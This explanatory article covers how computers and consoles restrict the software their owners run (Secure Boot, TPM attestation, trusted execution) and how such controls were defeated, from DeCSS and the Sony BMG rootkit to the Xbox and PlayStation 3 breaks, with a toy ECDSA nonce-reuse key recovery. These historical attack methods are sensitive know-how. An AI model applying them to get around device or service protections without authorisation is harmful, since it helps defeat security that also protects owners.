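# Kernel, firmware and hardware controls on what personal devices may run, and how they have fared under attack

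## How a computer can be made to refuse software its owner wants to run

By default, a personal computer runs any program its owner gives it. Since the early 1980s, companies have tried to make exceptions. Software publishers have tried to stop copied disks from starting, film studios to stop players from making copies, console makers to block games they have not approved, and operators of online games to block cheating software. Many of these measures are called digital rights management (DRM), which means technical restrictions on how a customer may use a purchased file or program. All of them have to work on a machine in the home of the person they restrict.

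Over four decades, controls on what software a device may run have moved from ordinary programs into deeper parts of the machine and out to remote servers. The same mechanisms now appear in proposals to limit which AI models people can run on their own devices. Understanding why some controls lasted years and others days requires knowing how a computer's software is layered, how one piece of it checks another, and what it takes to defeat a check.

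### The layers of a machine

From top to bottom, a modern computer has these layers:

- Applications, such as a browser or a game. The processor keeps them out of one another's memory and away from the hardware.
- The kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and every other program. A driver is code loaded into the kernel, usually to operate a device, and it has the kernel's full powers.
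- Sometimes a hypervisor, software that runs beneath an operating system and can observe or alter what that system sees.
- Firmware, software stored in a device or on the motherboard that runs before or beneath the operating system. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that it stays in place when the power goes off and that many devices rarely or never receive an update to it.
- The chips themselves, which execute everything above and may hold code and keys that the manufacturer fixed at the factory.

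A program can learn about the machine only through the layer beneath it. Suppose an anti-cheat program asks the kernel for a list of everything running. If the owner has loaded a driver that drops one entry, the program receives a shorter list and has nothing to compare it with. Inspecting memory directly doesn't get around this, because the kernel controls how the program's addresses map to physical memory.

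For *SubVirt*, King, Chen and colleagues (2006) built two experimental pieces of malware, one for Windows XP and one for Linux, that installed a hypervisor underneath the existing operating system. The operating system kept running much as before, but now as a guest, and security software inside it could not see the intruder's files or activity. King and colleagues describe this as a further step in intruders' long move to lower layers of the system. Early intruders replaced the programs that list what is running. When detectors caught them, intruders moved into the kernel, and detectors followed. When both sides are in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage, and the side that better anticipates the other wins.

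The advantage of the lower layer has limits. A hypervisor sees disk blocks and raw memory, so someone has to work out which bytes are a file or a password. Software in an upper layer can also find clues to what is running beneath it, such as operations that take longer than they should. But these clues are too unreliable for a control that must hold against millions of people, so defenders also keep moving their controls to lower layers. Those controls still depend on whatever lies beneath them. Windows has protections that rely on a hypervisor, and Microsoft acknowledges in *Force firmware code to be measured and attested by Secure Launch* (2020) that they work properly only if the firmware and hardware below them are trustworthy.

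### Blocking, reporting and withholding

A control can block any code that fails a test, as when a console starts only games signed by its manufacturer. The test runs on the owner's machine, so an owner who can alter it, or run code at a lower level of the system, can defeat the control.

A detection system lets the code run and reports it to someone else. For example, an anti-cheat driver can recognise a cheat in memory and report the player's account. Detection deters people only if the report is accurate and someone acts on it.

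Withholding means that the company keeps back something the user needs, such as a decryption key, a security update or a place on a game server, until it is satisfied. There is no local test for the owner to remove. Withholding works better when the need is continuous, as in an online match, which requires the server throughout. It is weaker for films, because the playback device needs the decryption key only once and the key is then in the owner's possession.

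Most current systems combine the last two. The device sends a server a report on its own software, and the server provides what the user wants only if the report is acceptable.

### Signatures and the root of trust

Computers that block software usually rely on code signing. The publisher runs a program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes unpredictably if a single byte of the file changes. The publisher then uses a private key to compute a signature on that number. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A valid signature establishes who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but it is not evidence that the code is free of flaws.

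Devices apply the test in a chain. Code fixed in the hardware checks the firmware, the firmware checks the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), the bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks its drivers. The chain has to begin with code or a key that nothing else verifies, called the root of trust. Manufacturers try to make the root physically unchangeable, because an owner who can rewrite it can approve anything later in the chain.

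The usual control on PCs is Secure Boot, a firmware check that lets only code signed with accepted keys start the machine. Microsoft's *Secure boot* describes two lists that the PC maker stores in the firmware, one of signers and files that may load and one of those that may not. A file on both lists is blocked. A separate store holds the keys that can change the lists, and Microsoft requires PC makers to include a key that lets it later allow new operating systems or ban files known to be bad. Such a ban is a revocation, which withdraws trust from a key or signed program after a flaw or leak.

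Someone physically present at an ordinary PC, such as its owner, can change the Secure Boot settings through the firmware's menus. Secure Boot on a PC is therefore mostly a defence against malware, and flawed signed code has repeatedly undermined it. A console uses the same cryptography but has no menu for changing these settings.

### Measured boot and the TPM

Measured boot records a hash of each piece of start-up code but does not block any of it. The UEFI Forum's *Chain of Trust Introduction* (2019) contrasts measured boot, which tries to detect and report unauthorised changes, with Secure Boot, which validates each section of code that loads before the operating system.

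The record must be stored where the software it describes can't edit it. PCs use the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a chip or firmware component that stores boot measurements and signs reports of them. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace it to the malware of the late 1990s and to the problem that "software cannot effectively verify itself", because malicious code can switch off an antivirus program that has the same privileges. The designers wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made the chip passive, which means it answers commands from software and never inspects the machine on its own initiative.

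Its central feature is a set of registers that software cannot write to directly. Software can only send a measurement, and the TPM then applies one rule:

new value = hash(old value || measurement)

The two bars mean "joined end to end". In a toy version of the rule, every value is a two-digit number, and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing the joined four-digit number by 97. The register starts at 00. In the right-hand columns, someone has altered the bootloader, changing its measurement from 27 to 28.

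| Step | Normal measurement | Register | Altered measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot block measures firmware | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Firmware measures bootloader | 27 | 4127 → 53 | 28 | 4128 → 54 |
| Bootloader measures kernel | 63 | 5363 → 28 | 63 | 5463 → 31 |

The kernel is the same in both runs, but the final values differ because each value depends on every measurement before it. The firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the altered bootloader's measurement is already in the register when its code starts. The altered bootloader could still send a false measurement for the kernel. In the toy version that works, because sending 60 instead of 63 gives 5460, whose remainder is 28, the expected answer. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2^256 attempts.

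Real TPMs have many registers, so that an examiner can judge each stage of start-up separately, and the computer also keeps a readable log. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the chip, describes the registers as a way to validate that log. Anyone can apply the register's update rule to the log entries and check whether the result matches the register's value. The weak point is the boot block, which runs first and which nothing measures. Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected, because anyone who can rewrite it can send the TPM the expected measurements for every later stage.

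Software can also seal a key to particular register values, as Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption does. In the example, if a key were sealed to the value 28, the TPM would not release it on the machine whose register reads 31.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed report of a machine's state, which a server checks before it grants access. With a TPM, Osborn and Challener describe the exchange roughly like this:

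1. The device asks for access, and the server sends back a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software on the device passes the number to the TPM and requests a report.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the random number and signs the result with a key that it uses only for such reports.
4. The server verifies the signature, compares the register values with those it accepts, and grants or denies access.

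The random number stops a device from replaying an old report made before its software was altered. The server accepts the signature only because there is reason to believe that the key is inside a genuine chip. Anyone who extracts one of these keys can sign any register values.

A report also covers less than it seems to. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), an analysis for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that a report identifies software without judging whether it is good. Boot measurements describe code as it loaded, so if someone subverts the kernel an hour later, the start-up record stays the same.

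Attestation lets a service withhold data or access from devices that cannot prove they are in an approved state. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, lists among its uses the protection of a machine-learning model on a device the customer has bought. A protected part of the device proves its state to the manufacturer's service, which then releases the model, or a key to an encrypted copy already on the device. The document includes "potentially the customer themselves" among the attackers. Some online games now require attestation before a player can join.

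### Hiding memory from the kernel, and from other hardware

The protected part in that example is a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. A kernel can normally read the memory of the programs it runs. Here it can still start the protected program or deny it processor time, but the hardware stops it from reading the program's memory, often by encrypting whatever leaves the processor. Schoen described an early version, called memory curtaining, whose stated purpose was to protect the user's secrets even from an intruder who had taken over the whole operating system.

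These environments resist software attacks better than physical ones. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that physical attacks can expose the protected memory in readable form. On designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, the attacker can also extract that key and forge attestation reports.

Hardware can also get around these layers by accessing memory without going through the processor. Graphics cards, network cards and disks move a lot of data, and having the processor copy every byte would be slow, so computers let these devices read and write memory directly. This is called direct memory access, or DMA. The rules that separate an application from the kernel only restrict what the processor does. Unless something else checks its access, a DMA device could read a game's memory, or the kernel's, without involving any program on the machine.

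That further check is the IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and memory that limits which memory each device can reach. The kernel or hypervisor fills in a table of permitted areas, and the IOMMU rejects requests outside them. Like the layers above it, the IOMMU therefore gives no protection if the owner controls the software that fills in the table, or if a device starts accessing memory before the table has been filled in.

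### When the attacker owns the machine

Nearly all of these tools also protect owners, and most of the engineers who built them had that in mind.

| Tool | Protecting the owner | Restricting the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | Stops malware that loads before the operating system | Stops an operating system that the maker has not approved |
| Sealed key | Keeps a thief from reading a stolen disk | Keeps the buyer from opening a file in another program |
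| Remote attestation | Lets an employer's server turn away an infected laptop | Lets a game server turn away a player who changed their own software |
| Trusted execution environment | Hides passwords from a captured kernel | Hides a film's key from the person who paid to watch it |

The cryptography in the two right-hand columns is identical, but the attackers are very different. A thief has one machine, no password and some reason to hurry. Malware usually arrives over a network with few privileges and has to stay hidden from an owner who wants it gone. The owner has the password, can open the machine and work on it for as many years as they like, and can buy another if it breaks.

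Researchers call this the man-at-the-end attack. The *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) assumes that such an attacker fully controls both the software and the machine it runs on. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) observes that the defender can then rely only on protections inside the program and on whatever remote servers can enforce. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) therefore sets the modest goal of delaying attacks, and counts the hours an attacker wastes on failed approaches as part of the benefit.

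Schoen thought that computer security had rarely treated the owner as the adversary, and he proposed a change that would separate protecting the owner from enforcing rules against the owner. Under his "Owner Override", a person physically at the machine could tell it to attest to software it was not running. A virus could not do this, so a bank would still learn of an infection. An employer could keep the override for itself on computers it owned. The override would end enforcement against the owner, and Schoen acknowledged that attestation could then no longer prevent cheating in network games or support DRM. Supporters of the existing design replied that attestation was voluntary, since anyone could decline to give a report. Schoen answered that a choice means little once the services people depend on require the report. Both points are fair, but his thought experiment is more useful for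 predicting what a control can do. A measure that would still work under the override needs the owner's cooperation and will probably get it, while any other measure has to withstand the owner's attacks.

### What a break costs each user

Few owners have the skill to attack a chip or a kernel, but they don't need it if someone else's attack also works on their machine. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, assumes that somebody will defeat individual copies of every protection system, in hardware or software. The paper focuses on whether the knowledge gained from breaking one copy can be used to break the rest, and calls a system with this weakness "break-once, break everywhere". Security engineers more often use the term "class break" for a break that, once found, works on every device of the same kind.

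A simple formula captures the economics:

cost per user = F/N + m

F is the cost of finding the break, N is the number of people who share it, and m is the cost of applying it to each device, including parts, labour and the risk of damage. The figures below are invented. Both breaks cost $300,000 to find. The software break then costs each user $1 of effort, while the hardware break costs $150 in equipment and work per machine.

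| People sharing the break | Software break, per user | Hardware break, per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,001 | $3,150 |
| 10,000 | $31 | $180 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.30 | $150.30 |

With a hundred users, the two breaks differ little in price per user, but with a million, each user's share of F, the fixed cost of finding the break, is so small that m, the cost of applying it for each user, makes up most of the price. If the defender makes the break ten times harder to find, raising F to $3 million, the price of the software break for each of a million users rises from $1.30 to $4, which will deter almost nobody. A defender facing a large and motivated public does better by raising m, because it stays the same for each user however many share the break.

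The formula leaves out time. Biddle and colleagues note that vendors expect breaks and build systems that they can update in the field. If each update closes the hole, the attackers must pay F again each time, and ten updates a year at the original figures bring the cost of finding holes to $3 per user per year. That is still cheap, though the interruptions may annoy people more than the cost does. N also depends on price, because fewer people will pay $150 than $1, and with fewer users, each one's share of F is larger.

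For files, m can drop out almost entirely. Running unapproved software on a million consoles requires modifying all of them, but sharing an unprotected copy of a film requires modifying only one player, because everyone else can play the copy on an ordinary machine. The cost per user becomes (F + m)/N, or about 30 cents with the invented hardware figures. The $150 obstacle on each device therefore protects the device's behaviour but does almost nothing to keep a file secret if the device can open it.

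## Copy protection in software, up to the Sony rootkit of 2005

In the early 1980s, most programs for personal computers came on floppy disks that customers could copy in a few minutes. Publishers responded by putting irregularities on the disks, such as a sector that always produced a read error. Ordinary copying programs did not reproduce the irregularity, which the game or spreadsheet checked for before starting. Makers of expensive business software often supplied a dongle instead, a small device that plugged into a port on the computer and returned the correct response when the program queried it.

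Both methods depend on a test inside the program, which the owner can find and change. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that tying a program to one machine requires an identifying device or number that the owner cannot fake, and checking code that is hard to alter. They observed that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by then. Dongles also cost publishers sales, because customers turned to unprotected competing programs or to cracked copies of the same program.

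Films are harder to protect than programs because a protected program only has to resist alteration, while a film player must also hide a decryption key from the player's owner.

### DVDs and one exposed key

Commercial DVDs carry films encrypted with the Content Scramble System, or CSS, which reached the market with the first players in late 1996. It has three levels of keys, each 40 bits long:

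- Title keys decrypt the film itself.
- A disc key decrypts the title keys.
- Player keys, which the licensing body issued to makers of approved players, decrypt the disc key. Each disc holds about 400 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key.

The 400 copies were there to allow revocation. If one maker's key leaked, the studios could omit the matching copy from future discs. That maker's players would then be unable to play new films, but other makers' players would still work.

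In October 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a small Windows program that saved the film on a DVD to a hard disk without its encryption. They had obtained the algorithm and a key by reverse-engineering a software player, by most accounts XingDVD, whose maker had barely disguised the key. The key could decrypt every DVD then on sale, because each disc carried a copy of its disc key for that player. Revoking the player's key could protect only discs not yet pressed, and within weeks even those were vulnerable, because Frank Stevenson, a programmer who studied the published algorithm, showed that flaws in the cipher let him calculate a disc key without any player key. Trying all 2^40 possible keys at a million attempts a second would take about 13 days. Stevenson's method needed about 2^25 steps, or roughly half a minute at the same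 speed.

CSS had lasted about three years, but this overstates how well it resisted attack. Biddle and colleagues point out that it was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made sharing films practical. This complete technical failure did not stop DVD sales from growing for years after DeCSS.

### The ban on circumvention

The studios' main remedy was legal. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also prohibits supplying tools to circumvent those measures or to defeat controls on copying. Eight film studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, and in August 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered him to stop posting DeCSS or linking to it. An appeals court upheld the order the next year. Copies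 of DeCSS were still easy to find on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts, as Biddle and colleagues record. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

The Act exempts some research under certain conditions. Programmers may circumvent a control to make their own program work with another. Encryption researchers may do so if they first try in good faith to get permission, and security testers may if the computer's owner or operator has authorised the test. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, but these cover only circumvention itself, not the supply of tools for it.

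A contest run by the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels and technology companies, soon tested how safe researchers were under these rules. SDMI planned to embed an inaudible watermark in recorded music, which players would detect and use to restrict what the owner could do with the recording. In September 2000 it published samples of its candidate technologies and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could defeat them. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and an online checker showed whether they had succeeded.

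A team that included Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed. It gave up any claim to the prize so that it could publish. In April 2001, the record industry warned the team by letter that publication could expose it to legal action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The team went to court to establish its right to publish, and presented the work that August, after the industry said it did not intend to sue. SDMI suspended its work that year without agreeing on a watermark.

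Any player that looks for a watermark also lets an attacker check whether an attempt to remove it has worked, a weakness that the contest reproduced. Biddle and colleagues add the commercial objection that a player that refuses some files is worth less to a buyer than one that plays everything, so few people would choose it unless the law left no alternative.

### Can a program hide its own workings?

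XingDVD had hidden its key badly, so its failure left open whether better hiding would have worked. Software engineers call such hiding obfuscation: rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but is harder to understand. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), by Barak, Goldreich and five colleagues, defined obfuscation as perfect if anything an attacker could efficiently work out from the rewritten code could also be efficiently worked out by choosing inputs and seeing only the outputs. The paper proves that no method can achieve this for every program.

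The core of the proof is a pair of artificial programs. Choose two long random numbers, a and b:

C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if program P, given a, returns b, and 0 otherwise

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C's code and get a 1, which shows that C isn't a program that always returns 0. They couldn't learn this from two sealed boxes, because they would have no code to give D, and C would return 0 for every number they tried unless they happened to guess a. The full proof combines C and D into one program, and Barak and colleagues go on to construct encryption schemes whose keys no obfuscation can hide.

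These constructions are contrived. The theorem rules out a universal tool that makes any program as opaque as a sealed box, but it does not show that a particular program, such as a DVD player, is impossible to obfuscate. Nor does it rule out scrambling that only delays an attacker by some months. It also permits weaker guarantees, including one proposed in the same paper, under which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs that do the same job. Cryptographers have since found ways to achieve this, but their methods are far too slow for ordinary software.

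Even a sealed player would not be enough to stop people copying films. It still has to turn the disc into pictures, and an owner who can record those pictures doesn't need the decryption key.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues applied that idea to a whole market. They use the term "darknet" for all the ways people share files without permission, from swapping disks at school to file-sharing networks. They assume that someone will defeat any given protection system, that users will copy works that interest them, and that fast connections link those users. If so, once one copy is circulating, stronger protection on the others makes no difference.

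Felten condensed this to "break once, infringe anywhere" on his blog, Freedom to Tinker (2002), and concluded that copy protection must be perfect to work at all. The paper itself is more careful, arguing that even weak protection is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, because each group has to find its own copy. Most real cases lie between isolated groups and instant worldwide sharing, and there how well protection works depends on how quickly copies spread. The paper also warns sellers that tighter restrictions can drive away paying customers, because a protected song is less useful than the same song from the darknet. In this view, vendors have to compete on price and convenience.

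### What Sony BMG put on its music discs

Record labels, unlike film studios, could not encrypt their discs, because ordinary CD players can play only unencrypted audio. A label that wanted to restrict copying on computers had to get its own software onto the buyer's machine, where it would interfere with other programs.

Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, bought two such systems, XCP from the British firm First4Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm of Arizona. On October 31, 2005, the Windows expert Mark Russinovich reported that he had found a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) on his own computer while testing a rootkit detector, and had traced it to a Sony BMG disc. *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by Halderman and Felten, gives the fullest technical account.

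When a buyer put an XCP disc into a Windows PC, a feature called autorun started the installer, which displayed a licence agreement. While it waited for an answer, the installer checked whether any of nearly 200 copying programs was running. If it found one, it gave the user 30 seconds to close it and then ejected the disc. Once the user accepted the licence, XCP placed drivers in the kernel, between the CD drive and every application. If any program except XCP's own player tried to read a protected disc, the drivers replaced the music with noise. The player let the user make three copies.

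Another driver hid every file, running program and setting whose name began with a particular prefix. Windows keeps a table that directs each basic request, such as listing the files in a folder, to the part of the kernel that handles it. XCP's driver altered several entries so that those requests went to its own code, which got the true answer, removed the items with that prefix and passed on the rest. XCP's own programs received the full list. The company was using against owners the same technique that some owners use when they load a driver to conceal a cheat from an anti-cheat program.

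The driver did not check whose files it was hiding. Any malicious program could hide from the owner and from security software by taking a name with the same prefix, even if it lacked the privileges to install its own rootkit. Halderman and Felten cite two Trojan horses that did this.

As copy protection, the software achieved little. It had no effect on Apple or Linux computers. On Windows, users could stop it from starting automatically by holding Shift while inserting the disc. XCP kept its count of remaining copies on the PC, so a user could save the machine's state, make a copy, and then restore the state to reset the count. Sony BMG even sent instructions for making unprotected files to customers who wanted to put the music on iPods. Halderman and Felten judged the two systems no harder to defeat than simpler ones from a few years earlier.

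Halderman and Felten doubt that the label ever expected to stop file sharing, for the reason given in the darknet paper, which they cite. They think it wanted to discourage people from copying discs for friends. The vendors had a further motive, because software already on millions of PCs could also restrict copying of other labels' discs, which made it more valuable. As start-ups, they also had less reputation to lose than Sony BMG. Halderman and Felten infer these motives from the companies' incentives, not from internal documents, but the account fits what the software did. MediaMax copied almost twelve megabytes of files to the PC before it displayed its licence, and left a driver there even if the user declined.

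### The uninstallers

Neither system came with an uninstaller. Deleting XCP's files by hand could disable the CD drive, because Windows was still set to load the missing drivers. To get the official uninstaller, a customer had to fill in two online forms and wait several days for emails.

The uninstaller created a worse security hole than the rootkit. It used a web browser component that could download and run a file without checking where it came from or who had made it. The component stayed on the PC after the uninstall, so any website the customer later visited could use it to install any software. The uninstaller for MediaMax, which came from a different company, had the same flaw. MediaMax also kept its program files in a folder that any user of the PC could alter, so someone with a limited account could plant code there for a more privileged user to run. Sony BMG issued a patch, but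 Halderman and Felten found that applying it could trigger the attack it was supposed to prevent.

### Discs, machines and settlements

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2007) puts sales at about 3 million discs with XCP, 8.4 million with MediaMax 3.0 and 5.7 million with MediaMax 5.0. Other totals are higher, partly because they include unsold discs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) says that manufacturers produced 6.6 million XCP discs.

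Nobody outside the companies could count the affected computers. The closest attempt relied on XCP's player, which contacted a server whenever someone played a disc. This gave the server the album's identity and the user's internet address. To find the server, a PC queries a nameserver, a machine that looks up internet addresses and stores recent results. Kaminsky (2005), in *Welcome To Planet Sony*, queried nameservers around the world and found at least 568,200 that had stored addresses connected with XCP. He thought the number of PCs could be in the millions. EFF, the digital-rights group for which Schoen wrote, cautioned that many computers may share one nameserver and that one request can leave traces on several.

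Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs in November 2005. Sony BMG and both vendors then settled a nationwide class action. In December 2006 Sony BMG reached agreements with California and Texas worth at least $1.5 million, according to CRN's *Sony Settles Rootkit Suit With 39 More States*, and two days later it agreed to pay at least $4.25 million to another 40 states. Customers who had damaged their PCs trying to remove the software could claim up to $175.

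Sony BMG settled with the FTC in 2007 without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement requires the company to disclose restrictions on the packaging, get consent before installing anything and provide a working uninstaller. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), it also forbids hiding protection software or giving it misleading names. The order does not forbid copy protection, and in reply to a public comment the FTC (2007) declined to use the order to set security-testing standards for such software.

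The Los Angeles Times editorial comment *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) objected that the ban on hiding this kind of protection made it almost certain that users would defeat it. That is probably true, though hiding had not made XCP effective either. Halderman and Felten describe a more general conflict, in which owners defend their computers by knowing and controlling what runs on them, while this type of protection depends on taking that knowledge and control away. Sony BMG stopped releasing such discs, but film studios and game publishers kept developing their own protections.

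The case also showed how section 1201 could delay public warnings about security flaws. According to EFF, Halderman and Felten knew of security problems in the discs weeks before Russinovich's report, but delayed disclosing them while they took legal advice. In November 2006 the Librarian of Congress created an exemption for researchers who circumvent protection on music CDs in good faith to investigate or fix security flaws. A broader exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015, and the Librarian widened it in 2018. Like all such exemptions, it lets researchers break a control but does not permit them to distribute tools for doing so.

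## Game consoles and phones that run only signed code, 2001 to 2026

Console makers have often sold the machine for less than it costs to build and earned the money back on games, so they want it to run only games they have approved and customers have paid for. Sony BMG had to install its restrictions on PCs that other companies had designed, but a console maker chooses the chips, writes the firmware and operating system, and signs every game. Apple has similar control over the iPhone. Hardware restrictions on what owners can run should therefore have their best chance of working on these devices.

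Some owners attack the restrictions to play copied games. Others want to install Linux or run homebrew, which is software that hobbyists write without the maker's approval. Jailbreaking a device means removing its restrictions so that it will run any of these.

### The hidden key in the first Xbox

Microsoft released the Xbox in November 2001, after developing it hurriedly from ordinary PC parts. The operating system was in a flash memory chip, which an owner could rewrite or replace. To check the operating system, Microsoft put 512 bytes of start-up code in another chip on the motherboard, where nobody could change them. This hidden code, the root of trust, used a 128-bit key to decrypt a small bootloader from the flash chip, then checked the result and ran it. The bootloader checked the kernel, and the kernel checked the signature on each game.

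Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, found the hidden code after discovering that the Xbox did not use what appeared to be start-up code in its flash chip. When he applied that code's decryption method to the rest of the chip, he got only noise. He then overwrote the code and the Xbox still started, so the processor had to be reading its first instructions from somewhere else. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes the code in the flash chip as a clever decoy, but *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) says Microsoft's build tools had included an old version by accident.

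Huang recorded the hidden code as it travelled unencrypted to the processor over a bus, a set of wires between chips. Reading it directly from its chip would have required stripping the chip layer by layer and using an electron microscope. Microsoft was relying on the bus being too fast to record. Commercial equipment for doing so cost more than $25,000, but Huang built his own board for about $50 in three weeks of spare time. He then tried each 16-byte stretch of the recorded data as the key until one produced readable output.

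Every Xbox contained the same key, so a key extracted from one console worked on all of them. The only remaining obstacle was the hidden code's check of the decrypted bootloader, which looked only at the last four bytes. Microsoft had encrypted the bootloader with RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could rewrite the middle without changing those four bytes. The check would have been reasonable with a cipher in which one altered byte scrambles everything after it.

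Microsoft threw away thousands of chips and made new ones with a different key and an extra check. The Xbox Linux Project, to which Steil belonged, extracted the new code within two weeks of the revised consoles going on sale. The extra check used a cipher that a standard textbook warned against using this way, because flipping two particular bits left the result unchanged. Microsoft didn't replace the chips again, which Steil attributes to the cost.

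### Steil's seventeen mistakes

Many of the mistakes on Steil's list come from saving money or time. Microsoft switched from AMD to Intel processors late in development, and apparently did not retest the code that was supposed to halt the console after a failed check. That code depended on a quirk of AMD's processors. Intel's processors instead executed whatever the attacker had left at the next address. Microsoft also ran games with the kernel's full privileges, probably for speed, so a game that mishandled a doctored saved-game file gave the attacker control of the whole machine.

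Microsoft's attempts to revoke flawed Xbox software failed. The Linux group had found a flaw in how the console's menu program read its fonts. Microsoft fixed the program, but the hackers reinstalled the old version, which still had a valid signature. When Microsoft blocked the old version, they used a second signed program with the same flaw, and Microsoft blocked that one too. They then used a third, which came on the disc of every game with online features. Microsoft did not block it because that would have stopped those games from working.

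Steil draws two lessons that can be checked against later consoles. He thinks Microsoft united its enemies by using one system to shut out Linux users, homebrew programmers and pirates, who could all build on one another's discoveries. He also argues that designers should either make an attack impossible or not try to prevent it, because making it harder does not significantly hinder so many skilled people.

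The Xbox 360 of 2005 corrected much of this. Microsoft put the start-up code and keys inside the processor, encrypted parts of memory, and added a hypervisor that allowed only signed code to run. It also included fuses that an update could permanently burn to stop the console from running older firmware. Pirates bypassed these protections by changing the disc drive's firmware so that it reported copied discs as genuine.

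### The number Sony used twice

Sony never let the private key for signing PlayStation 3 software leave the company, so the console, released in November 2006, had no equivalent of the key that Huang recorded. In December 2010, the hacking group fail0verflow announced that it had worked out the private key anyway, and four of its members showed how in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010).

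The signature method is called ECDSA. The signer takes these steps:

1. Compute the file's hash, z.
2. Pick a secret random number k, the nonce, and calculate another number, r, from it.
3. Combine them with the private key d to get s = (z + r·d)/k.

The signature is the pair (r, s). All of the arithmetic is modulo n, a very large prime known as the group order, which means that only remainders after division by n count. The method is safe only if k is different for every signature, and Sony had used the same k repeatedly. Since r depends only on k, it was the same each time as well. Two signed files therefore gave:

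s1 = (z1 + r·d)/k

s2 = (z2 + r·d)/k

Subtracting the second from the first removes r·d, the only part that contains the private key. What remains is s1 − s2 = (z1 − z2)/k, and from that anyone can find both secrets:

k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2)

d = (s1·k − z1)/r

Suppose n = 23, the private key d = 7, and the signer always uses k = 5, which we will say gives r = 9. The numbers below divide evenly and stay under 23, so ordinary arithmetic is enough.

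| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company signs a file with hash 12 | (12 + 9×7)/5 | Signature (9, 15) |
| Company signs a file with hash 2 | (2 + 9×7)/5 | Signature (9, 13) |
| Attacker finds the nonce | (12 − 2)/(15 − 13) | k = 5 |
| Attacker finds the private key | (15×5 − 12)/9 | d = 7 |
| Attacker signs a new file with hash 17 | (17 + 9×7)/5 | Signature (9, 16) |

The console cannot tell the last signature from a real one. An attacker can also see from the repeated 9 that the company has reused its nonce.

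Sony made this mistake in its own offices, so no hardware in the console could have compensated for it. The group first needed other flaws, because the signatures were inside encrypted files. One of the programs that loaded the system software copied a list into memory without properly checking its length, which let the group extract the decryption keys. The hypervisor gave less protection than it should have, because it didn't enforce the rule that only signed code may run. Sony later issued firmware with new keys, but it could not change the first loader in consoles it had already sold, and bushing and colleagues regarded those consoles' chain of trust as permanently broken.

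### Did the loss of Linux bring in the attackers?

The same talk included a table of how long each device went unbroken. The times in this selection run from release to the first break.

| Device | Year | Time to break | What the first attackers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew |
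| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew |

The PlayStation 3 is the outlier. The group's explanation was that Sony had originally let owners install Linux, so the people who usually broke consoles first had no reason to try. Sony left this feature out of the slimmer model in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with an update in April 2010. By the group's count, the PlayStation 3 lasted only 12 months after Sony closed it to Linux, about as long as the Xbox 360. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* also reported the loss of Linux as the group's motive.

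The table supports part of this, since in almost every row the first people to break in wanted Linux or homebrew, and piracy came later as a side effect. Steil made the same point in 2005, writing that no Linux hackers had attacked the PlayStation 2, which also officially supported Linux.

The American hacker George Hotz defeated the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010, three months before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles. He started his attack from Linux, where he could run his own code, and Sony removed it at least partly in response to his success. The first break that ordinary owners could use was a commercial USB device, which appeared that August and quickly led to piracy. Its sellers had a reason to break the console whether or not they had a grievance about Linux. Pirates had already defeated the PlayStation 2's security even though that console supported Linux.

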